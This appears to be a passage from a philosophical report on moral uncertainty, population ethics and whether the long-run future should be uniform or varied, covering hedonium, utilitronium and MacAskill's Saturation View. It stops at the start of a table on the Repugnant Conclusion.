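Equalising ranges also gives too much influence to views that sort actions into two groups. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, imagine that Sophie can save her family from a murderer by lying. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with a ceiling worth ten billion happy lives and a floor worth ten billion lives of agony. If both views have the same range, lying is as wrong on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. On this method, she shouldn't lie even if her credence in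 the ban is only 0.000001%.

### Making the variance equal

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that two views with equal credence should influence decisions equally. They propose scaling the values each view assigns so that every view has the same variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. An absolutist view puts most options into two groups with very different values, so its variance is large for its range. Equalising variance therefore shrinks its values, and Sophie's small credence in it has less influence.

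They support this with a geometric argument. With two options, we can plot each view as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives them. A view that is indifferent between the options lies on the diagonal and has no influence, and a view's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal. For any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal distances require equal variances. But this assumes we measure distance in a straight line. If we count only the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equalising ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a second argument for equalising variance, based on the principle that a tiny increase in the credence of any view should improve the expected result by the same amount, as judged by that view.

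Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate the variance across all the choices a person might face. If she recalculated it for each choice, she could end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and she couldn't treat a small lie as trivial for a utilitarian but serious for a Kantian. But to calculate it across all choices, she needs a probability distribution over everything she might be able to do. They suggest using the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change when she learns something, such as the size of the universe.

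According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, equalising variance makes the safe and upside options about equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead, but the ranking depends on the background distribution of futures. The upside option wins if we give a best feasible future a 1% chance, common-sense utopia 50%, the worst feasible future 1% and extinction the rest. The safe option wins if we reduce the chance of the worst feasible future to 0.01%. The standard deviation of the view with only a ceiling then falls from about 995 to about 100, so each unit of value on that view counts nearly ten times as much. The less likely dystopia is in the background distribution, the more weight we have to give to the upside option's fixed 10% chance of it.

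If the value of the future has tails as heavy as those in Wilkinson's Aquila game, its variance is infinite and the method doesn't work. Baker objects more generally that scaling views in this way makes decisions insensitive to the stakes. A view on which everything matters a million times more ends up with the same numbers as the original. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another researcher who worked on the project, describes the search for a principled method as, in a certain sense, a failure.

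### Comparing the views in pairs

We could also look for cases where two views seem to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling agree about the value of bad things, since both count them linearly. The two views with ceilings seem to agree about the value of good things, because any reason for setting the ceiling at a particular level applies equally to both.

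In the example above, the worst feasible future is worth −1 on the view with no limits and −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling. To make these equal, we multiply every value on the view with no limits by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on that view and 1 on the other two. The safe option averages about 167 and the upside option about 1,667, so the upside option is far better.

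This method respects differences in stakes, but a view with little credence can determine the choice. About 8% credence in the view with no limits is enough to favour the upside option if the remaining credence is divided equally between the two views with ceilings. If we replace the 10% chance of dystopia with extinction, a credence of about 1 in 93,000 is enough. This is fanaticism about moral theories instead of outcomes. Baker points out that putting a ceiling on value in some theories doesn't help, because anyone who is really uncertain will give at least a little credence to a theory without one.

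The pairs we choose may also be wrong. The method relies on utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing bads, agreeing about how bad suffering is. But a negative utilitarian might give suffering far more weight than an ordinary utilitarian does, and the structure of the two theories doesn't rule this out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance and pairwise comparison the most plausible methods. Both methods make the gap between extinction and a best feasible future larger for the unbounded view than for either of the others. They therefore think unbounded views should have more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction. In a footnote, Forethought offers a reason to doubt this. Before knowing what the universe was like, someone with an unbounded view would want most of her influence in worlds where people could create far more value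 than they can here, perhaps infinitely more, and would accept very little influence in our world in exchange.

### When population size decides the result

Greaves and Ord argue that in some choices the scale hardly matters if enough people are involved. They consider someone who divides her credence between several views of population ethics, including the Total View and the Average View. If she averages these views, she will agree with the Total View when the number of people is large enough, however little credence she gives it.

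Suppose a population of n people has an average wellbeing of 50, and we can add one person with a wellbeing of 10. On the Total View, this is always an improvement of 10. On the Average View, it makes things worse by 40/(n + 1), which approaches zero as the population grows. Someone with 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, using the same units for both, should favour adding the person once the population exceeds about 400. If she counts average wellbeing a million times more heavily, the threshold rises to about 400 million. Changing the scale moves the threshold but doesn't remove it, as long as the scale doesn't depend on population size.

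The same thing happens in decisions about reducing extinction risk or settling space. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the Total View increase without limit, while the stakes on the rival views that disagree with it remain limited. Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough for this to matter. They suppose humanity will last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, and that everyone alive today can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice is then 99 times as good on the Total View as it is bad on a view that counts only existing people, if helping an existing person has the same value on both views. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million.

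Critical-level views, on which adding a life is good only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, can compete with the Total View because their stakes also grow without limit. Having 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with a threshold of 20 has the same effect as having 50% credence in a view with a threshold of 4. If the wellbeing of future lives would fall below this combined threshold, averaging the views favours a smaller population.

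*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* gives a different argument for the importance of numbers. If the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks our options almost as a critical-level view does. Adding m people with wellbeing w to a huge population with average a changes the average by roughly m(w − a) divided by the size of that population, so the effect is proportional to m and is good only if w is greater than a.

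The main reply to Greaves and Ord is that their result counts against averaging. Many people reject the Total View because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, the Total View ranks some much larger population higher, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Averaging leads to a similar conclusion even for someone who thinks the Total View is almost certainly false, except that the lives must be slightly above her combined threshold. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with rejecting averaging for this reason. They also accept that methods designed to give views equal influence make it considerably harder for the Total View to dominate, though it still can on some of them. Their argument is therefore only as strong as the case for giving high-stakes views more influence.

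### Variety as a hedge

People may also be uncertain about which things are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This future could be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but it could lose almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. Conversely, a future of rich and varied lives could be a huge waste if only pleasure matters. A natural compromise is to use some star systems for each kind of future.

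Suppose someone has 60% credence in the pleasure view and 40% in the view that rich lives are what matters. For simplicity, suppose also that the best use of resources on one view is worthless on the other, and that the stakes are equal. If a share x of resources goes to bliss and the rest to rich lives, the expected value is 0.6f(x) + 0.4f(1 − x), where f gives the value of a share on either view.

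| Value of a share x | Best division | Expected value | Expected value of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | All to bliss | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| x (linear) | All to bliss | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| √x (concave) | 69% to bliss, 31% to rich lives | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With linear value, she has no reason to hedge. Every star system is worth 0.6 in expectation if she uses it for bliss and 0.4 if she uses it for rich lives, so they should all go to bliss. A credence of 51% would have been enough. But if the stakes were twice as high on the view that favours rich lives, every star system should go to rich lives, even though that view is less likely to be right.

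Hedging can sacrifice very little when the views have different shapes. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a linear view that favours bliss and 1% in a view on which one galaxy of rich lives achieves nearly all possible value. Setting aside one of the 20 billion galaxies for rich lives loses almost nothing on the linear view and secures nearly all the value on the other. The hedge is worthwhile unless the stakes on the linear view are more than about 200 million times as high. They might be that high if the stakes are set by pairwise comparison, since one solar system is only about one part in 10²² of what is possible.

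Risk aversion can also support a mixture. If she uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory and squares probabilities, she should divide the stars equally even when value is linear, unless her credence in one view exceeds about 71%, in which case she should give everything to that view.

She might also find something that does well on both views, such as lives that are blissful and rich. If these lives are worth 0.7 on each view, she can expect 0.7 from a universe full of them, compared with 0.6 from pure bliss. But if the best use of a star on each view is thousands of times better than nearly all others, blissful and rich lives may be worth very little on either.

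A person may also be unsure whether variety matters at all. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a uniform future would be worthless, and a 90% chance that variety only wastes resources. She should then choose a varied future if, assuming variety doesn't matter, it lowers the future's value by less than about 11%. If half the stars had to support lives only a tenth as good as the best kind, the loss would be 45%, so she should choose the uniform future despite the 10% chance that it would be worthless.

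## Why maximising can favour one kind of life copied everywhere

A uniform future can be the best one even if value is only linear. Suppose a civilisation controls N star systems with equal resources, too far apart to affect one another. It has to choose an arrangement for each of them, such as a crowded city, a forest or a computer full of happy minds. If value is separable, the total is

V = v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … + v(a_N),

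where a₁ is the arrangement in star system 1, a₂ the arrangement in star system 2, and so on. Each term depends on a single choice, so people get the highest total by putting the most valuable arrangement in every system. Because the systems are alike, the same arrangement comes out on top each time, and the best plan is N copies of it. The result is a uniform future, or monoculture. Convexity makes a difference to the best plan only if two arrangements tie for first place, since a linear view is then indifferent between all mixtures of them.

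This derivation doesn't determine the size of the repeated unit. If the best use of a star system is a society of a million very different people, the universe will contain countless copies of that society. If a small device can produce as much value per unit of resources as anything else, the universe may contain nothing but those devices. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, compare this pattern to tiling a floor, though they add that value might instead be highest in a few very large objects, such as planet-sized computers.

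The repeated unit need not be the best possible experience. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers robots that spread through space and create pleasure, on the assumption that better experiences take disproportionately more resources to produce. The robots would then do more good by creating mediocre experiences on many planets than by perfecting each planet. If their time were limited, they would get closer to perfection, because expanding through space brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that an experience of quality q takes 1 + q² units of resources. Experiences of quality 1 yield 0.5 units of value per unit of resources, while those of quality 10 yield only about 0.1, so a maximiser would fill the universe with the milder experience.

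### What variety costs

Suppose one good yields 1.00 unit of value per unit of resources and another yields 0.99. Splitting resources evenly between them yields 0.995 per unit, only 0.5% less than the maximum. On a linear view, nothing offsets this loss, so every star should go to the better good. If the value of each good instead grew with the square root of its resources, the better good should get only about 50.5% of the total.

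More generally, if a share s of resources goes to an alternative that yields a fraction r of what the best good yields, the loss is s(1 − r).

| Yield of the alternative | Loss from an even mix | Loss from giving it 1% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 49.95% | 0.999% |

Variety sacrifices little value when the alternatives are nearly as good as the best option. If a thousand goods with yields spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.00 shared the universe equally, total value would be only 0.5% below the maximum. If the distribution of value has a fat tail, so that the best option is hundreds of times better than most others, an even split between the best option and a typical alternative loses almost half of the possible value. Even then, giving 1% of the stars to something else would lose less than 1%.

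Some lives will always be close in value to the best one. A life that differs from it only in the person's favourite colour is presumably almost as good, but adding it brings hardly any variety. How much value is lost by choosing variety depends on whether *very* different lives can produce nearly as much value per unit of resources, and nobody knows whether they can.

### From Pareto and Anonymity to Homogeneity

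In a draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that making value concave in total happiness would not avoid monoculture, though the derivation from separable value might suggest it would. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of inhabitants. In Variety, people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, talents and achievements. All their lives are very good, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives an identical life.

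Two principles shared by almost all prominent theories of population ethics imply that Variety is worse, although most people would probably say it is better. Both principles refer to value-bearers, which are things that can have a level of wellbeing, such as lives or experiences.

- Pareto: a change that leaves the same value-bearers in existence, benefits at least one of them and harms none makes the world better.
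- Anonymity: how good a world is depends only on how many value-bearers it has at each level of wellbeing, so two worlds with matching numbers are equally good.

With three lives instead of a vast number, the argument looks like this:

| World | Lives and their wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Musician 100, explorer 98, gardener 96 | 294 |
| Variety* | Musician 100, explorer 100, gardener 100 | 300 |
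| Homogeneity | Three copies of the musician, each at 100 | 300 |

If the explorer and the gardener in Variety were raised to the musician's level while remaining an explorer and a gardener, the result, Variety*, would be better than Variety by Pareto. Variety* and Homogeneity both contain three lives at 100, so they are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. Variety* is only a step in the comparison, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could create it in practice.

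This argument applies to far more theories than the argument about star systems, because it doesn't assume that value is separable or linear. A low ceiling on total wellbeing makes the difference between 294 and 300 less important, but 300 is still better. Theories based on averages or equality also favour Homogeneity, which has a higher average and no inequality. As Forethought points out, any theory based only on levels of wellbeing either ranks Homogeneity above Variety or implies that the two can't be compared.

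Anyone who believes that Variety is better can reject Anonymity without caring *who* has the good lives. The value of a world could still depend only on the lives in it, if we count what kinds of lives they are as well as how well they go.

Rejecting Anonymity may not be enough. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, defends "heteric welfarism", the view that a world with more varied subjective experience is better, other things equal. He accepts that this also conflicts with Pareto. Suppose the gardener in Variety* could have lived exactly as the musician does, with a wellbeing of 100.1. Nobody would be worse off, and the gardener would be slightly better off, but the world would contain two musicians and no gardener. If variety is more than a tiebreaker, some gains of this kind are too small to make up for the loss of a whole way of life. A real drawback of valuing variety for its own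 sake is that the gardener then has a slightly worse life for the sake of a pattern that nobody may ever notice.

### Hedonium and the utilitronium shockwave

The best-known example of a monoculture comes from hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. In 2012, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In an online question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series*, Bostrom described how it might come about. He imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal that converts matter into computers and uses them to run euphoric minds. To save resources, the AI leaves out every mental faculty that isn't essential for pleasure. It might, for instance, simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory.

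The AI also takes any shortcut that is harmless by its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the stripped-down circuits may feel nothing, which would make the resulting universe worthless even to a hedonist. This problem is separate from uniformity, but uniformity makes it worse because every copy repeats the same mistake.

"Utilitronium" often means the same as hedonium. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, describes it as fairly uniform matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. He argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, seem committed to converting everything within reach into it, including people and animals. They would have to send out self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light, first across our galaxy and then the surrounding clusters of galaxies. This wave of conversion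 is the "utilitronium shockwave". If current physics is right, the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually stop it.

Pearce presents this as a consequence of classical utilitarianism, but he is a negative utilitarian himself, as his interviewer Ludwig Raal notes. Pearce says that under negative utilitarianism, our moral duties are complete once intelligent beings have eliminated suffering from nature. He therefore suggests that classical utilitarianism may threaten intelligent life more than negative utilitarianism does, although negative utilitarians have the reputation for welcoming extinction.

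He would prefer "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which people are always happy but become more or less so in response to events. Intelligence depends on sensitivity to how well things are going, so a mind permanently at maximum pleasure couldn't learn from success and failure. He argues that even classical utilitarians will need intelligent minds for the foreseeable future. This is a practical argument against converting matter into utilitronium early, and it gives a classical utilitarian no reason to keep such minds once machines can maintain the utilitronium without them.

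### How a mind without boredom could repeat one experience forever

A monoculture could also arise by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over, and so replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time.

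Yudkowsky gives other examples of a small omission with enormous effects. A mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether it had done either. An agent with no interest in subjective experience might make real discoveries that no conscious being ever enjoyed. He concludes that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one can destroy all the value of the future.

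A mind has to try new things to find better options, but Yudkowsky argues that it can do this without getting bored as humans do. He points to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a standard problem in AI, in which a system has to divide its effort between looking for better options and using the best one so far. Most systems with fixed goals would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. If a mind with 10²² stars used the resources of a million of them to search for the best possible experience, exploration would take up one part in 10¹⁶ of its resources, and repetition the rest. Humans want novelty even when it is no longer useful. Yudkowsky regards this as an accident of our evolution, so there is no reason to expect it in every kind of mind.

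Boredom is also hard to specify. According to MinibearRex's (2013) summary of Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, we don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, although both are repetitive. We do want to get bored with one level of a video game, even if the shade of its pixels changes. A mind with a rule against repetition could therefore still produce what we would regard as a monoculture if it counted trivial differences as novelty.

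Yudkowsky's example fits the derivation at the start of this section. A mind without boredom values each replay fully, however many others there are, so its values are separable across replays and it copies the best one. The example is therefore good support for the claim that a small change in values can lead to a uniform future, but it leaves open whether such a future would have lost all its value.

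Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, asks how good it would be if the entire history of the universe repeated exactly. If one run has value x, two runs might be worth x, 2x, something in between, or less than x. He imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory swimming happily around a ring-shaped pool, having exactly the same experiences on every lap. He thinks it would be wrong to stop the fish on the grounds that another lap was pointless, and concludes that repetition adds value, though perhaps less each time.

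If Schwitzgebel is right that repeating a joyful experience adds value, a universe of joyful replays is far better than an empty one, and *Value is Fragile* exaggerates the loss in this example. If repeats add nothing, the whole future is worth only as much as one experience, and Yudkowsky's conclusion is nearly correct. According to Livermore, Ben Bramble holds a similar view about individual lives, on which repeating a pleasure doesn't increase a person's lifetime wellbeing at all. But this seems very hard to accept about Schwitzgebel's goldfish. His case compares another lap with no lap, so we can agree that the fish should keep swimming and still think it would be better to fill the next pool with a different kind of fish.

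### Why digital copying matters

People have never had to weigh the value of variety against a gain in welfare because, as Forethought observes, institutions that tried to make everyone alike have usually made people worse off too. This could change if computers can run conscious minds. A future civilisation could search for the designs that produce the most wellbeing per unit of resources, copy the best one perfectly and run it in enormous numbers. Even identical twins grow up to be different people, but digital minds that run the same program with the same inputs will all have the same life.

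On a cosmic scale, the work of designing new minds would hardly limit variety, even though copying an existing software mind takes almost no work. Suppose designing a new kind of mind takes as many resources as running a thousand lives. Giving each of a million lives its own design would then take about a thousand times the resources of using one design for all of them. But a civilisation that ran 10²⁰ lives could have a billion different designs by using only about one hundred-millionth more resources. At this scale, variety would require a large sacrifice only if the best kind of life were much better than the others.

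A society could also become uniform without copying anybody. An online essay, *Utopic Nightmares*, imagines people who try to give every child the best possible start. They optimise genes and upbringing, and come to think it unfair to leave anything to chance, so everyone ends up with the same personality, ideas and skills. These people are trying to be fair to each child, not to maximise a total. But this outcome requires that there be only one best way to raise a person. If several upbringings were equally good, parents could choose different ones without disadvantaging anybody.

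### Is variety good in itself?

Forethought tests the intuition against monoculture by asking us to imagine a wonderful moment, such as falling in love or a flash of creative insight, that is far better than anything people have experienced so far. Suppose another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to create. A maximiser would create the second moment an almost endless number of times and never create the first. This feels like a tremendous loss, even though the total value is as high as it could be. The choice has the same structure as the earlier one between 1.00 and 0.99, but describing the moment makes it easier to care about the option left out.

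The preference for variety has a long history. According to the "principle of plenitude", which Forethought traces through Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, a perfectly good and powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind. In a passage quoted by Baum and Owe, Thomas Aquinas wrote that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. This history suggests that the preference isn't unique to recent philosophers. It is weaker evidence that the preference is correct, especially for people who don't believe in such a God.

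#### Variety within a life

If they could live for an extraordinarily long time, most people would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever. Forethought argues that if variety is good within a life, it is probably good across lives too. One way to link the two cases is to imagine an impartial observer who judges a world by how good it would be to live through every life in it, one after another. An observer who had to live the same life a trillion times might well prefer more variety.

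The obvious objection to this preference for variety is that we are imagining boredom. Forethought stipulates that the repeated experience is never boring, but people may not be able to imagine this, because everything they have enjoyed has become less enjoyable with enough repetition. Imagining an impartial observer makes the problem worse, because an observer who remembers the earlier lives will find the trillionth one tedious, although the person living it doesn't. If the observer has no memory of the other lives and experiences each one as its owner does, they can't notice the repetition at all. People might still prefer variety for reasons unrelated to how it feels, but a hedonist would say that no such reasons exist.

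#### First instances and copies

Michelangelo's original *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Forethought suggests that lives and experiences may be similar, in that the first of each kind may have special value and repetitions may have less.

These examples mix several factors. The first polar explorers faced dangers that their successors didn't, and the original sculpture has a historical connection to the artist. Schwitzgebel raises another doubt with the *Mona Lisa*. If there were a billion of them, each would presumably be worth very little, but this may only reflect our habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce. Experiences have no market price. The second person to fall in love enjoys it just as much as the first, and it would be odd to say that her happiness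 matters less because someone else fell in love before her.

#### The space capsule and the diversity box

Baum and Owe use a thought experiment to test whether diversity is valuable apart from its usefulness. The universe is about to be destroyed, except for the contents of one space capsule, which can hold either a cup, a ball and a shoe or three of the same object. They favour one of each, although nobody will ever see them. Because we might value these things as relics of humanity, they repeat the test with three unknown objects, a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which can exist only inside the capsule. They still favour one of each, even when a random process makes the selection. They conclude that diversity is sometimes good in itself.

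Boredom can't explain our preference for variety in the capsule, since nobody is there to be bored, but other explanations remain. If we know nothing about blarghs, we could be taking one of each as a hedge against filling the capsule with three worthless things. The capsule example would also imply that variety matters among objects nobody experiences, which conflicts with the view that objects matter only if some being experiences them. Livermore, who believes that variety of experience is good, sees no moral difference between a beautiful world and an ugly one if both are uninhabited. Someone who agrees with him but still wants three different objects in the capsule has some evidence that her taste for variety operates even where, by her own view, nothing is at stake.

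Baum and Owe also considered three people in excruciating pain and tentatively thought it would be better if all three had the same kind of pain. So they don't regard every kind of diversity as an improvement.

Baum and Owe explore how much diversity is desirable by imagining a box that maximises the diversity of whatever people put into it, without changing anything else. They lean towards the view that more diversity is better, but what counts as "more" depends on the definition. Diversity can increase with the number of categories, how evenly things are divided between them, or how different the categories are. A collection of 100 objects of 100 kinds has as many categories as possible, but its pattern is monotonous because each kind appears exactly once. Baum and Owe would prefer 80 to 90 kinds, with some more common than others. They present these figures as a rough intuition, and the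 figures seem hard to defend over 70 or 95.

#### Colonies of twins

Livermore's own test case involves people, and he tries to stipulate away the practical benefits of variety. In Copied Colonies, a society sends frozen embryos to distant stars. On the Unique Plan, each ship carries a different founding population of about a million. On the Identical Plan, every ship carries genetic twins of the same million people. Identical ships are easier to produce, so the Identical Plan leads to more colonies. Everyone has a life worth living, and Livermore asks us to assume that the copied colonies remain extremely similar.

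There are practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan. Different populations are less likely to succumb to the same unforeseen problem, and colonists might find their projects less worthwhile if they knew that others were doing nearly the same things elsewhere. To set these reasons aside, Livermore assumes that the Identical Plan produces more surviving colonies even with such problems, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies. Total wellbeing is then higher on the Identical Plan, but he still sees the greater variety of experience on the Unique Plan as a reason to favour it.

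This case is better evidence than the choice between repeating one experience and having many. Each colonist has a full and varied life, so boredom is less likely to influence our judgement. But people may still be unable to ignore the usefulness of variety. In every real case they know of, a population of near-identical individuals is fragile, and being told to assume otherwise may not stop this from affecting their judgement.

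Valuing variety also has awkward consequences for how we treat people. In another of Livermore's cases, a limited supply of medicine can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, homogeneous group. If variety matters, there is a reason to save the small group. Livermore accepts that this may conflict with treating people with equal respect, which he thinks might outweigh variety in such a case. He finds it easier to give variety some weight in decisions about which people will exist, such as the choice between Variety and Homogeneity.

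#### How much is variety worth?

Baum and Owe imagine a genie who will rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best. Tiling it with wellbeing might produce the most wellbeing, but very little diversity. They disagree about what to ask for. One would maximise other values first and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up a little of those values for more diversity.

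Their disagreement matters a great deal in the near-tie. If diversity only breaks ties, the good that yields 0.99 gets no stars. If an even mix is worth sacrificing 1% of the value, it is better than a monoculture, because it gives up only 0.5%. With a fat tail, someone who would sacrifice 1% can give only about 1% of the stars to other goods, leaving the rest of the universe uniform. So even a weak preference for variety for its own sake could prevent monoculture, as long as some very different lives are nearly as good as the best.

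The case for this weak preference is reasonable but not strong. The examples from art and from long lives have other good explanations, but the most obvious alternatives don't explain Copied Colonies. People who remain unconvinced may still want a varied future as a hedge against being wrong about what is good, though they would lose that reason if they became certain about it.

### What a hedonist can say about blandness

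A committed hedonist should admit that the future she recommends may be uniform, but deny that it is bland. Nobody in it is bored, and every experience is as pleasant as the available resources allow. If novelty or friendship would add enough pleasure to justify the resources they need, the repeated experience will include the feelings that come with them. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an online essay that argues for hedonium as the goal of AI development, suggests filling the universe with devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the height of bliss, whose every moment would be wonderful even though the scenario is repetitive to read about.

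She can also question the source of our reluctance. Pearce thinks utilitronium leaves people cold partly because they expect to lose themselves in it. But people seldom complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self in it, and he asks whether they would want something far more intense to stop if they could have it indefinitely. This is a fair question for anyone who objects to hedonium because it has no self or story. It doesn't answer the objection to the same bliss existing everywhere, since a person can want her own ecstasy to continue without wanting the universe to contain nothing else.

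The definition of happiness in *Hedonium is AI Alignment* has a related weakness. It ranks moments by which ones you would prefer to live again, but your preference may depend on what you have already lived through. Someone might choose the monk's bliss over a walk by the sea the first time, but choose the walk after a thousand repetitions of the bliss. A ranking of single moments can't represent this change. The hedonist has to reply that such preferences matter only if they affect how the moments feel.

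A hedonist should be equally direct about what the copies lack. If a device gives a mind the feeling of discovery without any discovery, then on her view that mind is missing nothing that matters. Many people will reject hedonism for that reason, but this objection is just as strong for one person attached to such a device as it is for a trillion copies.

Pearce also suggests a compromise in which people turn almost all of the reachable universe into utilitronium but leave an island, or an archipelago, of minds who enjoy gradients of intelligent bliss. A hedonist would lose almost no value by sparing the island, and Pearce expects that most objectors would care as little about what happened elsewhere as they do about a rock on the far side of the moon. He is probably right about those who only want to keep their own way of life. People who think the universe should contain many kinds of good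 lives would still object, because almost all of it would consist of copies.

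## The Saturation View and diminishing returns to similar lives

Someone who wants the future to contain many kinds of good life needs a value function that depends on the kinds of lives as well as the total amount of wellbeing. A ceiling on total wellbeing accounts only for the amount. One approach is to apply diminishing returns to each kind of life separately, so that the millionth copy of a life adds less value than the first, while the first life of a new kind still counts in full.

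The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, is the most explicit attempt to do this. Forethought published MacAskill's draft in April 2026, and he and Tarsney are turning it into a joint paper. MacAskill calls the draft a first stab and expects it to contain errors. An earlier version discounted lives directly for their similarity to others, but he dropped this because he thought it had serious problems.

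### From wellbeing to illumination

The theory applies to value-bearers of any kind, including lives and experiences. Each experience has a type, which depends on qualities such as whether it is joyful or awestruck, how complex it is and what it is about. Wellbeing isn't part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can differ in how good they are. The types form a landscape in which similar types are close together.

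MacAskill compares this landscape to a colour wheel in the dark, with an array of tiny lights above it. Each good experience sends current to the light above its own hue and to the lights nearby. More current makes a spot on the wheel brighter, but each addition brightens it by less, and its brightness can't exceed a maximum. The value of a world with only good experiences is the total brightness of the wheel.

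To calculate this, let tᵢ be the type of experience i and uᵢ its wellbeing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert wellbeing into intensity, f(uᵢ). In the simplest version, the intensity of a good experience equals its wellbeing.
2. Spread the intensity to similar types. A type s receives a fraction σ(tᵢ, s) = κ(d(tᵢ, s)/R(|uᵢ|)) of it, where d is the distance between the two types and R is the reach of the experience, which may grow with its wellbeing. The function κ is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of the reach. Adding up the contributions of all the good experiences gives the positive intensity at s, I⁺(s). The same sum for bad experiences, using the size of their negative wellbeing, gives I⁻(s).
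3. Apply a saturation function φ, which is concave and rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1. The result is the illumination at s.
4. Weight each point by its cap C(s), the most value available there, and add up the whole landscape.

The value of a world w is then

V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here μ measures the size of each part of the landscape, and the integrals are continuous sums over all types. MacAskill assumes the caps add up to a finite amount.

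The Saturation View treats near-copies almost exactly like copies. Both add almost as much value as the original at first, and both add less as that part of the landscape fills up. In a follow-up to the draft, Forethought contrasts this view with the idea that two identical experiences are literally one experience. If they are, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with a slightly different background colour adds full value, so the best future might contain countless lives that differ only in trivial details.

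When there are few similar lives, φ is nearly a straight line. The Saturation View then behaves just like the Total View, as Forethought's summary claims, but only if every experience has the same reach or we rescale the spillover so that a longer reach doesn't add intensity. Otherwise, the value of an experience grows faster than its wellbeing. On a flat landscape, doubling the reach covers four times the area, so an experience with twice the wellbeing and twice the reach would be worth eight times as much. Value would then be convex in the wellbeing of a single experience and concave in the number of similar ones.

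### A model with nine types

Forethought illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid of types. The centre cell is for experiences with wellbeing close to zero, whose intensity stays in that cell. The other eight cells are for experiences with higher wellbeing. Each of these experiences spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonally, so an experience in the middle of an edge reaches six cells and one in a corner reaches four. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and every cell has a cap of 1.

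Suppose a world has 54 units of wellbeing, all of one edge type. Each of the six cells receives 9 units, so its illumination is 9/10, and the value of the world is 6 × 9/10 = 5.4.

Now suppose the same 54 units are divided equally among the eight outer types, 6.75 each. A corner type sends 6.75/4, or about 1.69, to each cell it reaches, and an edge type sends 6.75/6, or 1.125.

| Cells | Intensity in each | Illumination in each | Combined value |
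|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 1.69 + 2 × 1.125 = 3.94 | 0.80 | 3.19 |
| Four edges | 2 × 1.69 + 3 × 1.125 = 6.75 | 0.87 | 3.48 |
| Centre | 4 × 1.69 + 4 × 1.125 = 11.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The total is about 7.6, compared with 5.4 for the uniform world. Adding copies can't raise the uniform world to 7.6, because one edge type can never be worth more than 6. A varied world can approach 9. Even 20 units of wellbeing spread over the eight types are worth slightly more than 6, which is more than any number of copies of one life.

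The grid greatly exaggerates how far an experience reaches. MacAskill thinks a single type should illuminate only a tiny part of the landscape, so a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. He also prefers "soft saturation", in which φ stays nearly linear until there are very many similar experiences.

### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. It is hard to avoid because two plausible steps lead to it, in an argument called the Mere Addition Paradox.

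| World | Population | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
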